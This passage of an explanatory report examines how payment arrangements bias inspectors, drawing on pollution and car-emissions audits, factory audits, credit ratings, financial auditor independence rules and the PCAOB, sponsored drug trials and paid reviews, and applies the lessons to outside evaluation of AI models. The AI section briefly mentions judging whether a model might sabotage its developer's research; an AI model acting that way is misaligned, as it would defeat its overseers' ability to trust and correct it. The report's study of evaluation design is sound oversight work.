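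Stations don't choose their locations at random, and those with many neighbours may differ in other ways, such as testing better-maintained cars or learning tricks from each other. Bennett and colleagues accept that they can't prove cause and effect, but they found the pattern mainly where stations had both a reason and an opportunity to cheat. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles had no customers to lose, and their pass rates didn't rise with the number of neighbours. Pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch stations, didn't rise either. Among stations in their first year, which badly needed customers, the effect was about four times as large as among established ones.

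A change in the testing rules provides further evidence. Mechanics can erase the fault codes stored in a car's computer, but this also resets several indicators that recover only after the car has been driven for a while. Inspectors could pass a car built between 1996 and 2000 with two of these indicators unset, but a newer car with no more than one, so it was harder to get a newer car through by erasing its codes. More competition was associated with more passes for the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones. It's hard to think of a difference between neighbourhoods that would produce all of these results.

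A fixed fee therefore doesn't prevent leniency if the customer still chooses the inspector. It may even encourage leniency, because stations that can't lower their prices have to attract customers in some other way. The inspectors mostly earned hourly wages, and earlier undercover investigations had found few bribes to individuals, so the leniency probably came from how the businesses were run.

### Who pays for factory audits

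Factory audits allow a more direct comparison between payers. Clothing, electronics and toy brands have auditors check whether their suppliers follow rules on child labour, working hours, wages and safety. A missed violation can be deadly. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan weeks after auditors had certified its working conditions. Locked emergency exits and barred windows trapped some of them.

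*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) uses one large auditing company's records of 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The brand paid for some audits, and the factory or an intermediary paid for the others. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or an intermediary paid, about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5. The paper compares audits of the same factory, so permanent differences between factories can't explain this result.

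The choice of auditors mattered too. Teams reported 4% fewer violations if a member had audited the factory before, even after adjusting for factories' tendency to improve with each audit. All-female teams reported 0.35 more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams reported nearly half a violation more. Teams also reported 0.14 more violations for each extra training course their best-trained member had taken. Four extra courses therefore went with about as large a difference as a change in who paid for the audit. This means an independent but poorly trained team could miss more violations than a well-trained team paid by the factory.

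No one back-checked these audits, so a shorter list of violations could mean that the factory had improved. For example, a factory seeking a certificate might pay for the audit and clean up beforehand. Short and colleagues reply that the brands nearly always decided who paid and, according to their interviews, didn't base that decision on the factory's record. Their results also held when they left out the 751 audits done under outside certification schemes. Leniency is the more likely explanation, but the evidence for it is weaker than in Gujarat, where the researchers had a second measurement to compare.

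### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

The two main American credit-rating agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), used to charge investors for bond ratings. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. Between those dates, both agencies often rated the same bonds, but only Moody's charged the issuers.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this overlap to study bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general change in the bond market wouldn't explain this, because it should have affected Moody's ratings as well. They estimated the average increase at about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category.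 The increase lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974.

An issuer that pays an agency may also share confidential information with it, which could make the ratings both more favourable and more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) provides evidence for this. After the agencies began charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to ratings paid for by investors. More optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies also predicted higher profits.

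S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality, where the temptation to be lenient was greatest. This supports the original interpretation that payment bought leniency, but it doesn't settle the matter, because issuers who paid more may also have shared more information. Payment may have both bought some leniency and given the agency better information.

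Better information seems a weaker explanation for the ratings Moody's gave to companies in which its own large shareholders had invested. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) covers 2001 to 2010, when Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5% of Moody's. Compared with S&P, Moody's gave more favourable ratings to companies in which these two investors had important holdings. The difference grew with the size and length of the holding, and Kedia and colleagues found that neither the companies' characteristics nor more informative ratings accounted for it.

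Competition between rating agencies has also been associated with higher ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch. According to Bennett and colleagues' summary, ratings rose and became less accurate. The rise may reflect improving finances among borrowers in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, rather than leniency, but that alone shouldn't have made the ratings less accurate.

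Having investors pay wouldn't remove the problem, because investors have their own interests. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings leaned towards the paying investor's preferences. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the rating.

Cole and Cooley think who pays for a rating matters less than how regulators use it. When the law lets a bank hold less capital against highly rated bonds, the bank may want a high rating whether or not it is accurate. Similarly, plants in Gujarat needed an audit to stay open but did not benefit from an accurate one.

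### How far AI evaluation resembles these markets

When AI developers pay for their own evaluations, they have much the same power over their evaluators as Gujarat's plants had over their auditors. They choose the evaluator and can hire someone else next time. Paying evaluators from a central pool would solve only part of the problem, because even evaluators that refuse fees depend on developers for access to the AI systems.

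Bond ratings suggest that a close relationship between inspector and firm may also have benefits. An evaluator embedded with the developer may write a better-informed report than an outsider would, even if the closeness makes the evaluator more lenient. A comparison of the two would have to measure how accurate their reports were as well as how favourable.

Back-checks are harder to apply to AI, though some results allow them. In Gujarat, an engineer could return to the same chimney, repeat the measurement and compare the two numbers. Similarly, if an evaluator reports that a model refused 98% of a set of dangerous requests, someone else can send the same requests to the same version of the model. This may even be easier than checking a chimney, because a stored model stays the same while a plant's emissions vary from day to day.

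A judgement that a model is unlikely to sabotage its developer's research combines many pieces of evidence, and there is no true reading to compare it with. If a second evaluator disagrees, that doesn't show which of them is wrong. Back-checks could still confirm the measurements behind the judgement. But if evaluators earned bonuses for accuracy on those measurements alone, they might put less effort into the parts of the judgement that no one could check.

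Random assignment works best when inspectors are interchangeable. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all certified to take the same kinds of readings. Few organisations can examine the most advanced AI models, and their specialities differ. OpenAI's four embedded evaluators, for example, have separate jobs. Evaluators may also need months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client takes a lot of work, but in the factory audits, returning auditors reported fewer violations.

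The car tests and the growth of Fitch suggest that having few evaluators might limit evaluator shopping. But there are also few leading developers. A New York testing station that failed a car risked losing one customer out of hundreds or thousands, while an AI evaluator with four clients paying equal amounts would lose a quarter of its income if one left.

Someone also has to act on honest reports. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cut their pollution because they expected severe penalties once the regulator had accurate readings. A more truthful evaluation of an AI model may change little if no regulator, customer or insurer would treat the developer differently after a bad result.

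Finally, AI evaluation produces far less data than factory auditing. Even if violation counts in factory audits varied only by chance around their averages, researchers would need about 270 audits of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 6.5 and 5.9 violations. Outside evaluators have published far fewer comparable reports on leading AI models, so a bias of that size could easily go unnoticed.

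## What do financial auditors' independence rules require, and have they worked?

Like pollution auditors in Gujarat, financial auditors take fees from the companies they judge, but they work under much stricter rules. The evidence is strongest for having a public body inspect auditors' work. It is mixed for limiting auditors' consulting income and for rotating the partners in charge, and weak for forcing companies to change audit firms. The ban on owning clients' shares rests mainly on common sense, because researchers have few auditors who own such shares to compare with those who don't.

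### Enron and the law that followed

Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding losses and debts in partnerships that it left out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved those accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Andersen had also done much of Enron's internal auditing, the checks a company makes on its own records and controls, so it was partly judging its own work.

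The consulting income gave Enron's managers a way to punish an uncooperative auditor without attracting attention. A public company that dismisses its auditor has to report the change, which may make investors wonder why, but it can cut the auditor's consulting work without explanation. Nobody has proved that consulting fees corrupted the Enron audit, and the audit fee alone, $25 million a year, was a strong reason to please the client. In June 2002, WorldCom, a telephone company that Andersen also audited, admitted to a huge fraud, and within weeks Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, required the partners in charge to rotate, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline audit firms.

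### What American auditors may not do

Most of the detailed requirements are in Rule 2-01 of *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Under the rule's general standard, an auditor isn't independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor couldn't judge impartially. METR applies a similar test to its own staff, but a financial auditor's judgment of its own independence can be overruled by a regulator.

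The limits on shares are the strictest. The audit firm, its "covered persons", and their spouses and dependants may not own any shares, bonds or options in the client. Covered persons include the audit team, everyone who supervises the audit up to the firm's chief executive, and the other partners in the lead partner's office. Covered persons' parents, siblings and independent children may own up to 5% of the client. Covered persons may hold the client's shares through a diversified fund if they own no more than 5% of the fund. Anyone who inherits forbidden shares must sell them within 30 days of becoming able to do so. The client may not invest in the audit firm either.

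An auditor also loses its independence if it provides the client with any service, including one unrelated to the audit, for a contingent fee. Fees fixed by a court or public authority don't count as contingent, so a regulator might be able to set accuracy bonuses like those in Gujarat, though a client couldn't offer them.

Rule 2-01 lists ten services that auditors may not sell to the companies they audit. An auditor may not act as the client's manager, recruiter, lawyer, broker or paid expert in a dispute. It also may not keep the client's books, design its financial computer systems, value its assets, make its actuarial calculations or run its internal audit, unless it can reasonably conclude that it won't have to audit the results. Tax advice isn't on the list. Most firms also may not pay audit partners for winning other business from a client they audit.

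A member of the audit team who wants a senior job at the client with influence over its accounts must first sit out a cooling-off period of about a year, or longer depending on the audit calendar. The largest audit firms must also require staff to report any job talks with a client promptly, and must then take them off the audit immediately and review the work they have already done. Under such a policy, the METR evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic couldn't have stayed on the assessment. Someone who moves from the client to the audit firm may not help audit any period when they worked for the client.

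Sarbanes-Oxley also took the hiring of auditors away from managers. The audit committee, made up of directors who are not company executives, appoints the auditor, sets its pay and supervises its work. The committee must also approve in advance any other services the auditor provides, except minor ones.

### Dependence on one client

Rule 2-01 doesn't limit the share of an audit firm's income that may come from one client, but the international ethics code for accountants does. In *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021), the code's publisher, the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), sets the limit at 15% of the firm's total fees for listed companies and other clients of wide public interest. If one client's fees exceed that limit for two years in a row, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review the second year's audit before the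 firm gives its opinion. After five such years, the firm must give up the client unless a regulator or professional body agrees that continuing would serve the public interest, for instance because no other firm could do the work. For other clients, the threshold is 30% for five years, and crossing it leads at most to an outside review.

A firm with clients of equal size needs at least seven of them to keep each below 15%. The AI evaluator imagined earlier, with four equal clients, would be well over the limit at 25% each.

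A 2014 European Union regulation is stricter than American law in several ways, particularly on how long an audit firm can keep a client.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Lead partner | 5 years on, 5 off | 7 years on, 3 off |
| Other audit partners | 7 years on, 2 off | Gradual rotation of senior staff |
| Audit firm | No limit | 10 years, then 4 off; countries may allow 20 with a public tender or 24 with a joint audit |
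| Fees for permitted other services | No cap | 70% of the average audit fee over three years |
| Tax advice | Allowed if the audit committee approves | Barred, though countries may allow it if the effect on the accounts is immaterial |
| Client paying over 15% of the firm's fees | No fixed rule | After three years, the audit committee considers an outside review; if the excess continues, the auditor may stay at most two more years |

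Suppose a company paid its auditor €10 million, €11 million and €12 million for its last three audits. The fee cap is 70% of the average, so the company may pay the auditor at most €7.7 million for other services. The cap applies once the auditor has sold such services for three years in a row. Under this cap, with a steady audit fee of $25 million, Enron could have bought at most $17.5 million of permitted services from Andersen. The ban on internal auditing would also have ruled out some of Andersen's work for Enron.

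### Did consulting weaken audits?

American companies began disclosing what they paid their auditors for other services in 2001, which let researchers test whether those fees affected audits. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) compared the fees with two signs that managers had manipulated profits. The first was large discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' estimates and that a statistical model of the company's business can't explain. The second was a profit that only just met or beat analysts' forecasts. Each sign was more common among companies that spent relatively more on other services from their auditors.

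*Do Non-audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) tested whether consulting fees made auditors of financially distressed companies less likely to issue going-concern opinions, which warn the public that a company may not survive the next year. Managers dread these warnings, so a compromised auditor should issue fewer of them. The study found no link between the fees and the opinions. DeFond and colleagues suggested that auditors' fear of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighed the money.

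Both findings could be right. A missed bankruptcy is public and can lead to lawsuits, whereas a slightly generous estimate of unpaid bills may never be discovered, so a biased auditor would have more reason to accept the estimate.

The evidence about estimates is fragile, however. *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew, 2003) adjusted discretionary accruals for companies' financial performance and found no systematic sign that consulting had compromised auditors. Companies also choose how much consulting to buy, and a fast-growing one may need more advice and have more erratic profits even if its auditor is independent.

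A later correction to a company's published accounts is clearer evidence that an audit failed. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) found no consistent link between these corrections and the fees auditors received for designing computer systems or doing internal audits, two of the services that Congress had banned. Companies that bought tax services from their auditors had fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditors understood those companies better. Some miscellaneous services were associated with more corrections.

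There is mixed evidence that banning these services makes audits more accurate, but a better case that it helps independence in appearance. Frankel and colleagues found that share prices did slightly worse when companies disclosed high consulting fees, which suggests that some investors trusted those accounts less.

### Does rotation help?

Rotating the audit partner should interrupt the gradual slide that Moore and colleagues call moral seduction, because a new partner has no earlier decisions to defend. But the new partner also knows less about the company and may miss things the old one would have caught.

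*Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) uses unusually direct evidence from China, where the researchers could see the corrections that auditors made to companies' accounts before publication. Auditors made more corrections in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The rise in the last year suggests that partners are more careful when they know a successor will soon look through their work.

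The benefit was harder to find in the United States. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, used the PCAOB's confidential data and found little sign that audits got worse during a partner's term or better when a new partner took over. American audit firms may prepare successors so thoroughly that the handover causes little disruption and brings little fresh scrutiny. The evidence for partner rotation is therefore mixed, though rotating partners costs much less than changing firms.

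Congress also considered requiring companies to change audit firms periodically. According to Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011), after heavy lobbying by the accounting industry, the law required only the rotation of partners and staff. James Doty, the PCAOB's chairman at the time, raised the idea of firm rotation again because the board kept finding in its reviews that auditors were too enthusiastic about their clients. Richard Hatfield, an accounting professor who had studied both kinds of rotation, replied that changing firms would have little benefit beyond that of changing partners. The United States never adopted firm rotation.

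Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since the 1970s. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, found that Italian audits tended to be worse in a firm's first years with a client and to improve later. Myers, Myers and Omer (2003), in *Exploring the Term of the Auditor-Client Relationship and the Quality of Earnings*, likewise found less extreme accruals at American companies that had kept the same auditor for longer. The American result is hard to interpret because auditors may drop troublesome clients early, leaving mostly sound companies with long-serving auditors. This is less of a problem in Italy, where the law sets a date for the change.

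These studies are strong evidence that firm rotation does not improve the average audit. Rotation might still help by ending the occasional relationship as bad as Andersen's with Enron, a benefit that would barely show up in an average across hundreds of ordinary companies.

### Shares, job offers and large clients

The best available evidence for banning auditors from owning shares in their clients comes from credit ratings, where Moody's rated companies more favourably if its own large shareholders had invested in them. The ban restricts auditors little, since they can invest in thousands of other companies, but it is hard to enforce. In 2000, an outside review of PricewaterhouseCoopers, one of the largest audit firms, counted more than 8,000 breaches of the independence rules, mostly forbidden investments.

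TXCPA's *Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules Governing Auditor Independence* (2022) criticises the SEC for changing the rules in 2020 without addressing extensive evidence that firms comply poorly. Several of the changes loosened the rules. One allowed some student loans from audit clients. Another shortened the look-back period for American companies going public, so that most earlier ties between company and auditor no longer count if the auditor followed the rules that applied at the time.

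Evidence on auditors who take jobs with their clients is mixed. *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (Menon and Williams, 2004) found larger unexplained accruals at companies that had a former partner of their audit firm as an officer or director. *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Quality* (Geiger, North and O'Connell, 2005) found no such pattern at companies that hired executives from their auditor. The evidence from credit ratings is again clearer. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that analysts who later went to work for a company they rated had inflated its ratings before they left. A cooling-off period discourages such moves, but someone willing to wait a year can still try to please a future employer.

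Little direct evidence supports setting the limit on fee dependence at 15%. Reynolds and Francis (2001), in *Does Size Matter?*, examined local offices of the large American audit firms and found that they were no more lenient with their most important clients and, if anything, were stricter. But those offices belonged to well-known firms that had a lot to lose in lawsuits. The limit mainly addresses small firms that depend on one client, which may behave differently.

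### Why the client still pays

After these reforms, the company under audit still pays the auditor. IESBA acknowledges that a fee negotiated with and paid by the client threatens the auditor's independence. It accepts the arrangement partly because the people who use company accounts generally accept it.

Audit committees reduce the conflict by putting directors, rather than managers, in charge of the auditor. Directors are supposed to represent shareholders, who need reliable accounts to supervise the managers. But shareholders who plan to sell soon may benefit from accounts that make the company look better than it is, at the expense of whoever buys their shares. An audit committee could therefore serve its current shareholders faithfully and still fail to protect the public.

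The current system therefore depends heavily on outsiders who check auditors' work and can punish them. The PCAOB inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies every year, and firms that audit fewer at least once every three years. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, often the riskier ones, and check whether the auditors gathered enough evidence to support their opinion. They don't repeat the whole audit, so an inspection tests the result less directly than a back-check in Gujarat did. But the audit firm can't choose its inspector, and the PCAOB gets most of its money from a compulsory levy on public companies.

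*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. These auditors must register with the PCAOB, but some governments, including China's, refused to let its inspectors in. Once inspections were possible, auditors that the PCAOB could inspect issued going-concern opinions and reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls more often than auditors it couldn't inspect, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups hadn't differed in this way before inspections began.

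Countries that refused inspectors may have changed in other ways at the same time, so this evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment would provide. Other studies support the same conclusion. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) found that audit firms became more willing to report weak financial controls after inspectors had criticised their work on such controls. Investors also seem to notice inspections. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' profit announcements after their auditors came under inspection. The evidence for inspection is stronger than the evidence for any of the restrictions on auditors' own interests. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar body to supervise AI auditors.

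Auditors can also lose money in lawsuits over bad audits. Under the SEC's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence*, an auditor is no longer independent if its client agrees to cover the cost of the auditor's own negligence. Geiger and Raghunandan (2001), in *Bankruptcies, Audit Reports, and the Reform Act*, found that after a 1995 law reduced auditors' liability, they were less likely to have warned of a coming bankruptcy. This is consistent with liability keeping auditors careful, but other changes during the economic boom of the late 1990s could also explain it.

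Inspection and liability work better together than alone. In the earlier shading example, honesty cost the evaluator an expected $600,000, while a false pass cost only $250,000 (a 5% chance of a $5 million penalty). If inspectors review one audit in ten and spot a false pass 60% of the time, the chance of discovery rises to about 10.7% and the expected cost of a false pass to about $535,000, still less than the cost of honesty. If lawsuits also add $1 million to the penalty, a false pass costs about $642,000 and honesty becomes cheaper. Without inspections, the extra $1 million would raise the cost of a false pass only to $300,000.

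### The PCAOB since 2025

The PCAOB has been under political pressure. In May 2025, the House passed a bill to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the plan failed in the Senate. The board has since relaxed its most important recent standard, QC 1000, which governs how audit firms control the quality of their own work.

The version of the PCAOB's quality control standard that the SEC approved in September 2024 required firms auditing more than 100 public companies a year to appoint an external reviewer, who would have assessed the firm's main judgements about whether its quality controls worked. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Postpones Effective Date of New Quality Control Standard by One Year* notes that only 14 of more than 1,600 registered firms met that threshold in 2023. But those 14 firms audit most of America's big companies.

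The board postponed the standard from December 2025 to December 2026. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, pushed for the delay after hearing from audit firms, according to a Reuters report cited in *PCAOB to Consider Amendments to Quality Control Standard* (Lynn, 2026). In September 2026, the board voted unanimously to drop the external reviewer (Ho, *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*), a change supported by the Center for Audit Quality (2026), which speaks for audit firms. The SEC approved the amendments in November, and the standard takes effect on December 15 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

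The PCAOB (2026) said it wanted to reduce compliance costs without weakening protection for investors. Audit firms had objected to the original standard, and so had Peirce (2024), an SEC commissioner, who thought it was rushed but agreed that "troublingly high audit deficiency rates" justified a revision. A deficiency here usually means that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, and the accounts may still be correct. Even so, without an external reviewer, the largest firms will assess their own quality controls, and only the board's inspectors will check those assessments from outside.

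Other changes at the board are harder to judge. In August 2026, it was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*), but in November it added five specialist units to its enforcement division (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). Under its new five-year plan, the board intends to find poor audits faster through inspections and to concentrate enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). This focus is a sensible way to use limited staff, but it may let many breaches of independence go unpunished, because an auditor who favours a client for years may cause no loss that anyone can trace until the company fails.

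## Do paid reviews and sponsored studies come out more favourable, and does disclosure help?

Auditors may not own shares in a client, but medicine and online shopping have milder rules. A drug company may fund trials of its own drug, and a shop may pay for reviews, though both may have to disclose the payment to readers. Studies funded by manufacturers come out more favourable than others. Paid reviews are too generous when the payment depends on praise, but can be more critical than unpaid ones when it doesn't. Disclosure helps less than one might hope, and may help most by discouraging people from taking the money.

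### Studies paid for by manufacturers

The broadest summary of the medical evidence is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that reviews health research. It includes 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with studies that had other funding. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

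Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 60% of other studies had favourable results and 60% had favourable conclusions, the figures for sponsored studies would be about 76% and 80%. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

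The review doesn't support the claim by TranspariMED (2017), a campaign group, that sponsored studies also routinely show fewer harms. Only four papers had usable figures on harms, and the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Sponsored studies did about as well as others at assigning patients randomly, concealing the assignments in advance and following patients up. They did better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment, so sloppy methods don't explain the gap. A reader who graded the studies with a standard checklist would have trusted the sponsored ones at least as much. But the sponsored studies' conclusions matched their own results only 0.83 times as often as those of other studies.

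Sponsored trials may come out more favourable partly because companies pay for expensive trials only when a product already looks promising, so the products they test work more often. But this can't explain why, when companies test their drugs against each other's, the sponsor's drug usually wins, since the drugs can't all be better than one another. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) reviewed trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs and found that the sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90% of the company-sponsored trials. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* found that every company-sponsored study of these cholesterol-lowering drugs judged the sponsor's statin to be good value, even compared with rival statins.

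Sponsorship doesn't always inflate results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* looked at animal experiments and found larger benefits in the studies without industry money. A company deciding whether to pay for human trials may want an accurate answer, because it would lose a lot by fooling itself. Even so, 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored studies concluded in favour of the statin, compared with 21 of the 28 others, though chance could explain that difference.

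### How an honest trial can favour its sponsor

A sponsor can bias a trial in its favour before it begins by choosing the comparator, the treatment given to the other patients. Almost any active drug looks good next to a placebo. A rival drug will look weak if its dose is too low and cause more side effects if its dose is too high. Even if the investigators then run the trial perfectly and report it truthfully, doctors can't use the result to decide which drug to prescribe.

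The choice of outcome also gives the sponsor an advantage. Suppose several trials of a useless drug each measure ten unrelated outcomes, and each outcome has a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck. About 40% of the trials will then show at least one benefit, since 1 − 0.95^10 is about 0.40. If the investigators decide afterwards which outcome was the important one, they can report a real number from their data and still mislead readers.

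The sponsor may also decide which trials to publish. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) could measure this in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* because companies had to give the US drug regulator all their results. The regulator had judged 38 of 74 trials to be positive, and the companies published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published in a journal, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only three were published as failures. To doctors who read the journals, 94% of the trials therefore seemed positive, although the regulator had judged only 51% to be positive.

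The usual checklists miss much of this. They mainly assess how well investigators carried out a trial, which can be very well even when the comparator is weak, and unpublished trials aren't graded at all. Checklists do cover selective reporting of outcomes, but Lundh and colleagues found no difference there between sponsored studies and others, so comparators and unpublished trials may matter more. The graders may also have been unable to see which outcomes the investigators had left out.

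Results also seem to be more favourable when the sponsor has more control. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 company-sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those that also had other funders. The comparison is rough, because companies may look for partners for trials they expect to be risky, and researchers may cite successes more than failures. An AI developer that funds a comparison can likewise choose which rivals to include and which scores to publish, even if the comparison itself is honest. This is one reason to look closely at benchmarks that developers fund.

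### Fake reviews and Airbnb coupons

In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) studied Amazon sellers who recruit reviewers through private Facebook groups. Typically, the recruit buys the product, posts a five-star review and is then refunded by the seller. Sellers bought reviews for a wide range of products, including some that already had many reviews and high ratings. Buying reviews was associated with a significant but short-lived rise in a product's average rating. The study also used a temporary change in Amazon's policy to test cause and effect, and concluded that manipulated ratings have a large effect on sales. After sellers stopped buying reviews, their products' ratings fell and one-star reviews became more common, which suggests that the products were mostly of poor quality.

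Paying for reviews made them less favourable in an experiment that Airbnb ran between 2014 and 2016, described in Fradkin and Holtz (2021), *More Reviews May Not Help*. The experiment covered listings that had no reviews. If a guest hadn't written a review about eight or nine days after leaving, Airbnb offered a $25 coupon for one at some listings and sent only a reminder at the others. Guests got the coupon whatever their review said.

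The coupon offer raised the review rate by 53%, and the average rating fell. People with good experiences are more likely to write reviews without payment, so the coupon brought in less favourable opinions that would otherwise have been missing.

However, these more representative reviews did little for hosts or guests. Each extra review increased a listing's bookings by 9.1% over the next 120 days, but the stays were shorter, so Fradkin and Holtz found no detectable effect on revenue. Later guests at those listings weren't happier either. Most listings would have received a review soon anyway, and the coupon brought the first one forward by a median of only six days. Airbnb also displayed star ratings only after a listing had three reviews and rounded them to the nearest half star, which would have hidden most of the new information from guests.

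Fradkin and Holtz both worked for Airbnb during part of the research and disclosed that they had held Airbnb stock that might have been worth a lot to them. Their finding that an Airbnb policy was a waste of money is unflattering to the company, but readers can't know what they would have written about a more damaging result.

### Paying for a judgement or for a verdict

Airbnb paid guests to leave a review whatever it said, while the Amazon sellers paid for favourable ones. These two kinds of payment can have very different effects. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 buyers like a product and 200 don't. If nobody is paid, and 40% of the satisfied buyers and 20% of the unhappy ones write a review, there will be 320 good reviews and 40 bad ones. Then 89% of the reviews are good, although only 80% of buyers were satisfied.

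If the seller pays for any review, and 60% of each group writes an honest one, there will be 480 good reviews and 120 bad ones. That makes 80% of the reviews good, which matches the share of buyers who are satisfied. If the seller pays only for praise, 60% of the satisfied buyers might still write a review. Perhaps 30% of the unhappy buyers would also praise the product for the money, and 10% would complain anyway. There would then be 540 good reviews and 20 bad ones, so 96% would be good.

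Paying for a judgement whatever its verdict doesn't always keep it impartial, because it also matters who pays. Fradkin and Holtz note that a buyer who gets a rebate from the seller may return the favour with a kinder review, even if the seller attached no conditions. Airbnb, by contrast, earned fees from all its hosts and had little reason to care about any one host's rating. A drug company usually pays for a trial whatever the result, but it may also choose the comparator and decide what to publish. In an experiment by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, agents favoured their clients even when paid a flat fee.

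Paying for a verdict can also be harmless if the verdict is easy to check. With a bug bounty, for example, the company can try to reproduce each reported fault before it pays. A claim that a model is generally safe can't be checked this way, so a bonus for reaching that conclusion would be much more dangerous.

### The American rule on reviews

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, draws a similar distinction. Its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) bans fake reviews and buying positive or negative reviews. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the ban on buying covers any incentive that depends "expressly or by implication" on what the reviewer says. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) gives the example of offering gift cards only for five-star reviews.

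A business may still pay for reviews if it leaves the opinion to the reviewer. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, another law firm, notes that the FTC refused to use this rule to require disclosure of every incentive. The agency's Endorsement Guides already cover connections between reviewer and seller that readers wouldn't expect.

DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025) counted only one case alleging a breach of the rule by late December 2025, when the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies. The same day, the agency cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce detailed customer reviews from very little input. The original complaint hadn't alleged that any of Rytr's reviews appeared online, and the FTC's new leadership found no violation and thought the order burdened AI innovation.

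The FTC has been more active in 2026. In April, it accused TruHeight, which sells supplements that supposedly make children taller, of publishing several thousand five-star reviews by its own employees and of giving customers free or discounted products in exchange for more. The final order imposed a $4 million judgment, but the company and its owners couldn't afford it and have to pay only $750,000. In May, the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service over fake reviews, some allegedly by the defendants' relatives. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, reports that this complaint seeks civil penalties under the rule.

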